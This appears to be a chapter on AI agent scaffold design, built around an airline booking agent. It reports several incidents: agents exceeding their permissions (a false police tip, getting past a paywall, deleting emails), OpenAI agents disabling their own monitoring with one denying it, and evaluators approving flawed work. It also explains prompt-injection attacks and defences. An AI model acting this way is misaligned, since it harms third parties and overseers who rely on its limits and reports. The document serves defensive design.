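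A written list of prohibitions can leave a gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model filled in a police form with an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Software could have restricted the model to reading pages, except on sites the testers had approved. Such a rule also blocks actions that nobody thought to forbid, though it would have blocked many harmless forms too.

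In another case, Claude obtained Georgia vote counts through a dashboard whose data is normally sold. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, reports that no human had authorised this. The harm was small because the counts were public totals, but an agent that treats a fee as a technical obstacle could do the same where the harm would be greater.

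In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo adds that the new tooling blocked every case in the report, which is encouraging but gives little evidence of how it would handle cases Anthropic hasn't seen yet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier meant to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The software blocks an action only if the classifier flags it, so this limit is weaker than having no internet connection.

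### When persistence meets a limit

Prompts that urge an agent to keep going until the task is complete make this problem worse. An agent with that instruction treats both "payment service unavailable" and "this ticket allows no changes" as obstacles to overcome. It should wait for the payment service to recover, but accept that the ticket can't be changed.

The incidents suggest that agents often cross limits to complete their assigned task rather than to pursue some other goal. In its September 2026 assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its models took misaligned actions but never strayed from their assigned exercises, and sometimes tried to stop the task. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it.

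A designer can reduce the conflict by making refusals look different from faults. In the redesigned tools, OUTCOME_UNKNOWN means the agent should call again, while NOT_PERMITTED means it should inform the customer. The prompt can also define a refusal as a valid end to the task, so an agent that reports "your ticket doesn't allow changes" has succeeded. OpenAI's sample instructions for programs similarly allow a fixed number of retries, only for temporary failures, and require a clear report of failure if a result is still missing.

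The agent may not follow these instructions, so the scaffold also needs a limit enforced by software. It could end the run and alert staff the second time the agent tries something it isn't allowed to do. A badly configured permission would then end some runs that should have continued, but staff would hear about it the same day.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Agents also read text that neither the airline nor the customer wrote, such as web pages and attached documents. Someone may have planted instructions there for the agent to follow. Researchers call this prompt injection.

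A system prompt can't rule out the model following instructions in a document, because the system prompt, the customer's message and the document all reach the model as text in the same context. Training makes the model likely to prioritize the system prompt, but doesn't guarantee it. If the system prompt says to ignore instructions in documents, the model will follow that rule most of the time. If the rule held in 99% of independent attempts, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

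The line is also hard to word because an agent has to follow some of the text it retrieves. In the airline's original six-step run, a tool returned the fare rules, and the agent had to follow them when deciding what to charge.

Defensive designs try to limit what untrusted text can make an agent do. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds several such defences into the scaffold. It labels each piece of text with its source and a level of trust. It sorts tools by risk and gives the agent permits that expire after a certain time or number of uses. It also saves the state regularly so that it can restore an earlier one after detecting an attack. The labels matter because a filter that checks only the tool call can't distinguish a call prompted by the customer from one prompted by a document.

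Across three scaffolds and five attack scenarios, this design reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38% and successful attacks by about 42%, compared with no protection. Lin and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful for their main tasks. If the 42% is a relative reduction, about 58 of every 100 attacks that used to succeed still do, so installing such a system isn't a reason for an airline to give its agent more authority. The airline would also need to change the default labels, which mark tool results as less trusted than user messages, because its own fare rules arrive as a tool result and should outrank anything a customer writes.

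A stricter design keeps the untrusted text away from the agent that has authority. Suppose a customer attaches a medical certificate to get a fee waived. A separate model instance with no tools reads the certificate and returns three values: the patient's name, the date, and whether the patient is fit to fly. The main agent sees only those values, and code checks their types. A planted instruction doesn't fit into a date field, but it could still lead the reading model to return a false date, so staff should check the certificate before they waive a large fee. The design also loses useful information. If the doctor writes that the patient may fly only with a companion, the main agent won't find out unless someone has added a field for it.

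The airline could avoid the problem by sending every request with an attachment to staff. If 30 of its 1,000 daily requests have one, and staff cost $5.50 more per request than the agent, this would add $165 a day, slightly more than the cost of one wrong charge. With the narrow tools and a confirmation button, a planted instruction could do little more than make the agent propose a wrong change, which the customer would have to approve. The airline would probably do better to let this agent read attachments. If the agent could also issue refunds or write to other customers, sending these requests to staff would be well worth $165 a day.

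## Fixed workflows, open loops and built-in checks

Narrow tools limit what the airline's agent can do, but either code or the model still has to determine each next step. In a workflow, code does this and calls the model only for particular jobs, such as reading the customer's message. In an open loop, like the airline agent's so far, the model does it. Many systems combine the two. For example, a scaffold can let the model look things up in any order but handle the payment in code, or it can run a fixed sequence in which one step is a small open loop.

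### The airline task in three designs

In a workflow, code looks up the booking and calls the model to extract the new date and time from the customer's message. Code then gets a quote, shows the customer a confirmation button, makes the change and calls the model again to write the closing message. If each of the two model calls is right 99% of the time, 98% of runs succeed, compared with 96.1% for the four-step loop with narrow tools. The workflow can't skip the quote, get stuck repeating searches or stop before making the change.

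However, a fixed workflow handles only the requests its author foresaw. If a customer writes "the 18:40, unless the 15:20 has seats", the model has to fit two flights into a form with room for one. The airline can add a branch for this, but the next unusual request will need another. An open loop copes better because the model can request two quotes. But the model can again skip steps or stop early, and its sequence of steps varies between runs.

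In a mixed design, the model first sorts the requests, sending plain changes to the workflow and everything else to the loop, which adds sorting errors. If the model treats "move my wife to the 18:40" as a plain change, the workflow will prepare to move both passengers, and the customer has to notice the mistake on the confirmation button.

| Design | Failures it prevents | Failures it adds |
|---|---|---|
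| Workflow | Skipped steps, early stops, endless searches | Unusual requests forced into the standard route |
| Open loop | Requests that fit no prepared route | Skipped steps, early stops, endless searches |
| Mixed | Most of both | Requests sorted into the wrong route |

The best choice depends on what a failure costs. Suppose 800 of the airline's 1,000 daily requests are plain changes, every request is sorted correctly, and staff still cost $5.50 more per request than the agent. The table gives the daily cost of failures and extra staff time.

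| Design | If every failure costs $150 | If one failure in five does |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow, with the other requests going to staff | $3,490 | $1,580 |
| Open loop for everything | $5,910 | $1,180 |
| Workflow, with the other requests going to the loop | $3,570 | $710 |

If every failure results in a wrong charge, the airline does slightly better by giving the unusual requests to staff. With narrow tools, most failures should cost much less, which makes the mixed design clearly the cheapest.

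### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

Longer tasks have too many possible routes for a fixed workflow to cover, so designers often divide the work into roles instead. One model instance plans, another does the work and a third checks it. In March 2026 Anthropic described a scaffold like this that builds whole applications from a short prompt.

In its earlier scaffold, an "initializer" agent split the user's detailed specification into a list of tasks, and a coding agent built one feature at a time. Between sessions, the scaffold cleared the context and started a new agent with handover notes.

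In the newer design, a planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification. Anthropic told the planner to describe the product and the high-level design but leave out detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in those details would carry over into everything built on them. This fits the evidence that detailed guidance can hurt. The builder works in "sprints", building one feature in each. Before each sprint, the builder and the evaluator agree in writing on what "done" means. For the level editor of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

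Besides getting the builder's account of its work, the evaluator operates the running application through a browser, as a user would, and tests the program's interfaces and database state. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a set threshold, the sprint fails and the builder gets a detailed report.

Anthropic compared this scaffold with a single agent on the game-making program, using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to input. The full scaffold, which cost over 20 times as much, planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced playable games, although one level had a wall too high to jump.

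This is one comparison on one prompt, judged by the engineer who built the scaffold. It also doesn't separate the effect of the roles from that of spending more. For the same money, Anthropic could have run the single agent 20 times. If one attempt in ten produced a working game, the chance of at least one success would be 88%. Somebody would still have to play the 20 games to find it, which is the evaluator's job.

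Anthropic later dropped the context resets with Opus 4.5, which no longer tended to finish early as its context filled up. A radical cut to the scaffold made the results worse and left it unclear which parts mattered, so the engineer began removing one component at a time. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The planner stayed because without it the builder started work straight away and produced an application with fewer features.

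The simplified scaffold built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still found gaps, such as a record button that switched on and off without capturing any sound. It was less useful for judging musical taste because Claude can't hear. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do a task reliably alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* extends the argument about outdated instructions to scaffolds in general.

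### What makes a check strong

Guo and colleagues point out that choosing good context before each step improves that step but doesn't reveal when a run has drifted off course. That requires a check, and some kinds are much stronger than others.

The strongest checks run tests or inspect the state of a database. Code can compare the booking record with the quote that the customer approved, and the result doesn't depend on how confident the agent sounds. But such a check covers only what somebody wrote into it. According to Chen and colleagues, a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, came from weak tests or leaked training data. The airline's check can't detect that the customer meant Saturday if the approved quote was for Friday.

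Code can also check an action before the agent takes it. In *interwhen* (2026), a model reads the written policy for a τ²-bench domain and turns each rule into a small function. The function receives the tool's name, its arguments and the conversation so far, and returns whether the call is valid and why. The model may misread the policy, but staff can review the functions once instead of every run.

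When code can't test the condition, a separate model can help if it gets new evidence. The airline could give a second model the customer's messages and the proposed change, but not the agent's notes, and ask whether the customer agreed to that flight. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, cite a study in which verifiers that use the dialogue raised pass^4 on τ²-bench's airline tasks by 6 to 12 points. They also cite an analysis of τ-bench runs in which each wrong change to a record cut the odds of success by more than 90%, while errors in look-ups mattered little. The best time for the airline to run its check is therefore just before confirming a change.

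The weakest check is a model reviewing its own work. Chen and colleagues report that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. When a separate instance did the review, early versions found real problems, then dismissed them and approved the work. Making this evaluator strict enough took several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its prompt, but this was easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

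A checker with the same information as the agent also has less to work with. Suppose the agent misreads a basic economy ticket and writes "economy, fee $90" in its notes. A reviewer who sees only the notes will approve the charge. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express the general point with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the agent has seen and $M$ a message written from $C$. Then

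$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However capable the reader of $M$ is, it can't recover what the writer left out.

A reviewer that gets all of $C$ can do better, because the inequality limits the information in a text, not how well a model uses it. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents had evidence against their error and didn't use it, so a second look at the original record may well help. But an ambiguous record may mislead both models in the same way.

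Say the agent gets 4% of its charges wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors it is able to see.

| Wrong charges that remain | No reviewer | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers can see every error | 4% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| Half the errors mislead the reviewers too | 4% | 2.4% | 2.08% |

Adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the second row below 2%, but a single code check of the fare class might, because it doesn't depend on how a model reads the ticket.

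False alarms also cost money. Suppose the reviewer flags 3% of correct charges, and each false alarm costs an extra $5.50 for staff to handle. At 1,000 charges a day, that adds up to about $160. If the agent makes 40 errors a day, the reviewer prevents 32 of them and saves $4,800. If a better agent makes only one error a day, the reviewer saves an average of $120, which is less than the false alarms cost, so it is no longer worth using. This example illustrates Anthropic's point about evaluators.

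### Voting on each step

Comparing several answers to the same question can also serve as a check. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$ = 1,048,575 moves.

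MAKER uses fresh model calls for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The scaffold repeats the call for each move and counts each answer as a vote until one answer leads by $k$ votes.

Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins, it has $n+k$ votes against $n$, and any particular sequence of such votes has probability $p^{n+k}(1-p)^n$. Swapping right and wrong in that sequence gives one in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $(1-p)^{n+k}p^n$. The first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $n$ is. These are therefore the odds that the vote comes out right, and the chance of an error at each step is

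$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}.$$

The table applies this to a million steps with $p$ = 99%.

| Lead required ($k$) | Average votes per step | Error per step | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising $k$ from 3 to 4 increases the cost by a third and the chance of success from 36% to 99%. The lead needed grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

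Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with $k$ = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. A $k$ of 3 was enough because the model's error rate was well below 1%. The scaffold also discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

#### Are the errors independent?

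The formula assumes that one wrong vote doesn't make another more likely. An early test supported this, since two separate runs on 10,000 random steps had no errors in common. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent, at least when the scaffold accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted responses removed some of the shared errors.

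One step took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some responses the model read the list backwards, took disk 14 to be on top of a peg when it was at the bottom, and moved disk 13 there. The right answer eventually won, but this wasn't guaranteed. If each vote on a step is right only 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 77% of the time, so the whole run has at most a 77% chance of success. If each vote is right 40% of the time, the same rule gives the right answer only 23% of the time, and a larger required lead $k$ makes this worse. The same would happen with the hotel booking that Microsoft's test agent usually got wrong.

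#### Do other tasks split this way?

Voting also depends on tiny steps. If each call had to produce $m$ moves, two calls would agree only if all their moves matched. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost would rise by a factor of $1/p^{m-1}$ for the same $k$. With $p$ = 99%, that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

The puzzle is unusually easy to divide. A short list describes its whole state, every step has one right answer, and the prompt supplied the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to study execution and left finding strategies to later work. In a preliminary experiment, they had models split multiplication problems themselves, voting on how to split them. As $k$ increased, accuracy rose to 100% on problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% on those with six-digit numbers.

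Few of the airline's steps are like this. Its agent could vote on a ticket's fare class, and on which flight the customer means if the answer is just a flight number. It can't easily vote on a closing message, because two good messages rarely match word for word. It also has to vote before it acts, since three calls that each charge the card would charge the customer three times. Voting with $k$ = 2 would in theory raise the original six-step run's success rate from 94.1% to 99.94% for about twice the cost, but only if the errors are independent and every step has a single short answer.

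### One agent or several

Votes and reviews repeat a piece of work, while delegation divides it. The data processing inequality also applies to delegation, so a subagent's report can't contain more information about the answer than the pages it read. An agent that used those pages perfectly would do at least as well reading them directly. But models don't use long contexts perfectly, so a one-line answer about the fare may help the main agent more than two hundred pages of rules.

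Tran and Kiela compared a single model with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts, giving each design the same number of thinking tokens. The single model was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest. With 100 thinking tokens, the single model averaged 29.0% and a debate between models averaged 37.0%. With 500, the single model averaged 39.0% and the debate 38.0%. The models used no tools, so the comparison is more a test of reasoning than of agents.

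Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did test agents. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with the same tools and prompts and matched computing effort. The results depended heavily on the task. A team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate questions. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every multi-agent design did worse, by 39% to 70%. (These are relative changes, so a rise from 30% to 54% would count as 80%.)

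Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Their fitted model chose the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. The 45% threshold is less certain, because Yang and Shi note that the effect behind it is no longer statistically significant under Kim and colleagues' own stricter correction.

Kim and colleagues also found that separate agents whose answers the scaffold merely combined amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with errors spreading fastest in systems built around a hub and more slowly in decentralised ones. These findings can both be true, because a coordinator that checks its workers' claims can stop an error, while one that just passes claims on sends the error to every worker at once.

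For the airline, the most relevant study is Yang and Shi's, because its agents talk to simulated customers. They ran about 7,950 conversations on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. Their multi-agent design had an orchestrator that planned and spoke to the customer, a database agent that made the tool calls, and a policy advisor that the orchestrator could consult. It could use up to four times as many output tokens as a fairly long single-agent run. These are the results for the airline tasks:

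| Model | Single agent | Three agents | Three-agent runs that used up their budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.7% | 58.0% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7% | 62.7% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 55.3% | 51% |

The small gain for GPT-5 nano could easily be chance. Across all three domains, the three agents did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 model-domain combinations that passed the study's basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Runs that used up their budget accounted for about three quarters of the loss. With the budget limit removed in three of the weakest combinations, the three agents at best matched the single agent, and in one of those combinations they used 5.5 times as many tokens.

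The study found no clear evidence that the policy advisor prevented wrong changes to the records. Wrong changes caused 55 failures in 1,950 single-agent runs and 43 in 1,950 three-agent runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failures in which the agents never made a required change rose from 126 to 268.

Yang and Shi report a serious flaw in this design. The orchestrator planned without seeing the tool definitions, so 13% of its orders to change a record named tools that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of all such orders exactly as written. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised that share to 13 of 18, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this fix. The advisor also couldn't block an action. So the study is good evidence against dividing a customer conversation this way, but it doesn't contradict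 the gains from verifiers that check each change.

### One model in several scaffolds

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, list published results for two Claude models on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Four scaffolds appear in both lists:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 27.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 28.3% |
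| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Scaffold found by Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 37.6% |

On the same scaffold, the stronger model scores 30 to 41 points higher. Across the full lists, scores range from 58.0% to 81.8% for Opus and from 13.9% to 37.6% for Haiku, a spread of about 24 points for each model. So the choice of model matters more on this benchmark, but a poor scaffold can cancel much of a stronger model's advantage. The comparisons are uncontrolled, because different teams submitted most of the results and several had tuned their scaffolds to this benchmark. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the 81.8% from the published code. Chen and colleagues still list how to divide credit between model and scaffold among the field's main open problems.

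### Searching for a scaffold automatically

A coding agent wrote the scaffold used in the last row of that table. In Lee and colleagues' method, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 gets a folder with the code, scores and full logs of every scaffold tried so far. It chooses what to read, works out why earlier versions failed and writes new ones. The system tests these, adds their results to the folder and repeats the process. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds. The model being scaffolded stays the same throughout.

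The full logs turned out to be essential. On a text classification task, Lee and colleagues varied what the coding agent could see.

| Information besides the code | Median accuracy of the scaffolds | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The model-written summaries hardly helped. Summaries tend to leave out the details that connect a failure to a decision many steps earlier. Anthropic's engineer also improved the evaluator by reading its logs, so the airline should probably keep complete records of its failed runs.

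On test data that the search hadn't used, its best scaffold scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best human-designed one, and added less than a quarter as much text to the context. On nine new datasets, its lead shrank to 2.9 points. In a second experiment, the search produced a method for looking up solved examples for difficult mathematics problems. This method raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which weren't used in the search. A standard keyword search for examples raised accuracy by 3.4 points, so most of the gain came from looking up examples at all.

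The TerminalBench-2 result is weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for scaffolds and to test them. They checked the scaffolds' code for task-specific text, but a scaffold can overfit to the tasks without containing any. The 1.7-point lead over Terminus-KIRA with Opus also amounts to only one or two tasks.

Later work has varied the method. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), a model learns to edit its own scaffold without an outside coding agent, and an 8-billion-parameter model reached comparable results on the text classification task. *HERO* (2026) ran Meta-Harness with GPT-5 writing the scaffolds, and kept the original whenever no new one scored higher.

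The airline could run such a search on old requests if it kept some back for a final test. It would also need a scorer that checks the booking record. If the scorer judged only the closing messages, the search would favour scaffolds whose agents write convincing confirmations, whether or not they had changed the flight.

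## Keeping track of the task over a long run

The scaffold also controls what text the model still receives at step 200. The simplest method is to resend everything until the window is full, and many models now have windows of a million tokens. But Chen and colleagues point out that keeping information available across steps or sessions depends on the whole system, not just on how much text the model can take in. Even when a fare class is in a long context, the model may not use it to work out the fee.

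### Why a fuller context is harder to use

Suppose the line with the fare class takes 20 tokens. That is 1% of a 2,000-token context but only 0.01% of a 200,000-token one. Most of the rest is old tool output, and some of it closely resembles the line the model needs, such as other bookings or the rules for other tickets.

Old facts in the context also look current. If the agent checked for free seats at step 5 and somebody has since bought the last one, nothing in the context shows the change. If the agent checks again at step 60, the context contains two lists in the same format, though the model can usually tell which is newer.

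*Context engineering* (He, 2026), an Anthropic guide for developers, describes "context rot", the decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as its context grows. This decline starts well before the context window is full.

### Do current models still have this problem?

Newer models still become less accurate as the context grows, though less so than older ones. In the GraphWalks test, a model has to trace connections through a network written out in its context. According to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's figures from June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while the older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On an easier version, where the model only has to find the points that lead directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 with a million tokens. Models therefore handle simple lookups in a long context much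 better than tasks that combine many pieces of it.

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the best recent test on real work. It had three models fix up to 40 software issues in a row in one session, and compared the results with fresh sessions for each issue. With a context window of 200,000 tokens and summaries of older work, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within a point of their fresh-session scores. With a window of a million tokens, which held up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1.

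Consistency fell even in the smaller window. GPT-5.4's average score dropped by only 0.2 points, but the share of issues it fixed in all three attempts dropped by 7.6 points.

*EdgeBench* (2026) found the opposite effect of window size. Over 12 hours of work, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 at the end. It could keep files and notes in both cases. The findings may differ because of what the history contained. In Meta's sessions, most of the history concerned other issues, while an agent that keeps improving one piece of work can use much more of its history.

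*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) goes further and argues that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, causes the decline. In runs of 2 to 32 steps, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by 50% with a shortened one. Padding the context with extra text lowered success but didn't make it fall faster as steps increased. These runs are short, so they are weak evidence about contexts of several hundred thousand tokens, but they are a good reason not to shorten a context that is still small.

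### What each remedy keeps and loses

| Remedy | What the agent keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing old tool results | All messages, and a record of each call | The results themselves |
| Compaction | A summary of everything so far | Whatever the summary omits |
| Notes in files | What it wrote down, even in later sessions | What it didn't think worth writing down |
| Retrieval on demand | Access to the full, current source | Time, and facts it doesn't know to look for |
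| Fresh context with a handover note | The note | The rest of the conversation |

**Clearing** is the mildest option. The scaffold replaces old tool results with a short placeholder, so the model can see that it made the call and can repeat it. By default, Anthropic's version starts clearing at 100,000 tokens and keeps the last three results. In one example, an agent reads eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, so keeping three leaves about 123,000 tokens of documents in the context instead of 329,000.

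*LexiHorizon* (2026) used a similar method to train a search agent, keeping all its reasoning and actions in context but only the recent results in full. The agent made an average of 54.9 tool calls per question instead of 29.5, while the context in its longest runs shrank from about 121,000 tokens to 28,000. It also earned higher rewards in training, so the extra searches were probably useful.

The airline can safely clear an old list of seats, since a new search gives a better one. It should keep the result of `confirm_change`, which contains the receipt number, and Anthropic's version has a setting for exempting such results. Clearing also changes text near the start of the context, so the provider can't reuse its cached computation for what follows. Clearing a lot at once therefore takes less computation than clearing a little at every step.

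### Compaction

Unlike clearing, compaction summarises the user's messages too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two common triggers, a nearly full window and a fixed interval. Neither depends on what the agent is doing, so compaction could happen between the airline agent's quote and the customer's answer.

How well compaction works depends on the model. Anthropic reports that on BrowseComp, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic says the newer models are better at choosing what to remember. They are probably also better at searching, so the 41-point difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 doesn't measure the quality of their summaries. Sonnet's flat score is more informative, because it shows that extra room to continue after a summary didn't improve its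 results.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared five compaction methods in one scaffold on three kinds of long task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small models. Compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made little difference for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens up. No method beat a plain summary written by the model itself. Saving the full history to a file the agent could consult didn't help either.

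Using a cheaper model to write the summaries sometimes lowered scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, Opus 4.6 did about as well as before on the research papers, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Each benchmark had only a few tasks, each run twice, so smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

These agents could recover most of what a summary left out because their work was on disk, but being able to look information up again isn't always enough. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested agents that could query their applications again at any time, and their success still fell as the context budget shrank, most sharply on long tasks. An agent has to suspect that something is missing before it looks it up again. Froger and colleagues also found that a window of 32,000 tokens, which forces frequent summaries, cut accuracy on assistant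 tasks by 2 to 12 points even when each task had its own session.

Compaction can also fail without anyone noticing. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a wrong setting caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, so the scaffold fell back on a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated finished work, and their average run grew from 22 turns to 30. From run length alone, a developer might have thought the agents were being thorough.

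### Notes in files

An agent can also write notes to files and read them later. When Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a memory folder on BrowseComp-Plus, a related search test, the model's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 67.2%.

Anthropic's agents that play Pokémon show how much the quality of notes can vary. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. It had mostly recorded what other characters said. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into folders and had won three gym badges. One file listed lessons from the agent's failures, such as which wall was solid along its whole length. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that file-based memory improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

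Khanal and colleagues, by contrast, found that notes did not help on long and very long tasks. They tested ten models with the plain ReAct scaffold and with one in which the agent could save notes to a scratchpad. They classed the effect of the notes as harmful for six models and neutral for four. The largest losses in partial credit were 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral's 24B model.

The design of the scratchpad probably explains much of this. The scaffold inserted all the notes into the system prompt at every turn, whereas Claude opened its files when it needed them. Each run had a budget of 120,000 input tokens. An agent that writes a 60-token note at every second step of a 50-step run would spend half its steps writing notes and 36,000 tokens, or 30% of the budget, resending them.

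A run that ends within that budget also rarely outgrows its context, so most of the notes repeated information that was already there. The models matter too, since Khanal and colleagues tested only open-weight ones, and Anthropic's own comparison suggests that weaker models write poor notes. Nobody has tried both designs with the same models and tasks, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributes. Khanal and colleagues suggest testing notes that expire or that belong to a single subtask.

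Expiry would also help with mistakes saved in a file. In one of Meta's sessions, an agent wrote a script that fetched a user's contacts and stopped at 130. Later tasks reused the script along with its limit. Across 1,574 runs, agents whose scripts had such a limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for agents whose scripts checked whether they had fetched everything, though weaker runs may simply have produced weaker scripts. A correct note can also become wrong later, as when the airline agent records that a change costs $45 and the fare then goes up.

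### Retrieval on demand

When a fact may change, the agent can store where to find it instead of the fact itself. A note such as "fee: see fare rules, economy" stays correct when the fee changes. Anthropic adds that file names, folders and timestamps help an agent decide what to open, but that exploring this way is slower than having the material already in context.

The agent's context also has to indicate that there is something to look for. If the airline puts a strike notice in a separate file and the context doesn't mention the strike, the agent has no reason to open the file. The airline could include such notices in every context and leave the fare rules for the agent to look up.

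### A handover note

The most drastic remedy is to end the context and start a new one with a handover note. Suppose a customer with a return booking asks to move both flights and agrees to pay whatever the changes cost. The agent changes the first flight. Then the customer has second thoughts about the other one, and the conversation pauses overnight. The note could read:

```text
Request   Move both passengers on K7QX2M to Friday's 18:40, and on
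          their return booking, M4RT8P, to Sunday's 20:15.
Done      K7QX2M moved. $90 charged, receipt 70314.
Open      M4RT8P is still on Sunday's 12:30.
Consent   Customer agreed at the start to pay whatever changes cost.
Hold      Customer, 14:02: "Leave the return until I've asked my boss."
Recheck   Seats and fee for M4RT8P. The quote from 13:50 has expired.
```

If the "Done" line is missing, the new agent can look up K7QX2M and find it on the 18:40. If the "Recheck" line is missing, the tool rejects the old quote and the agent requests another.

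Without the "Hold" line, the customer pays for a change they had put off. The next morning they write "any news?", and the new agent finds an open request and advance consent. The fee is $90, below the $100 limit in the system prompt, so the agent confirms the change. Every line of the shortened note is true, and nothing in the booking record could reveal the mistake.

### Why summaries drop rules

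Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had asked her agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

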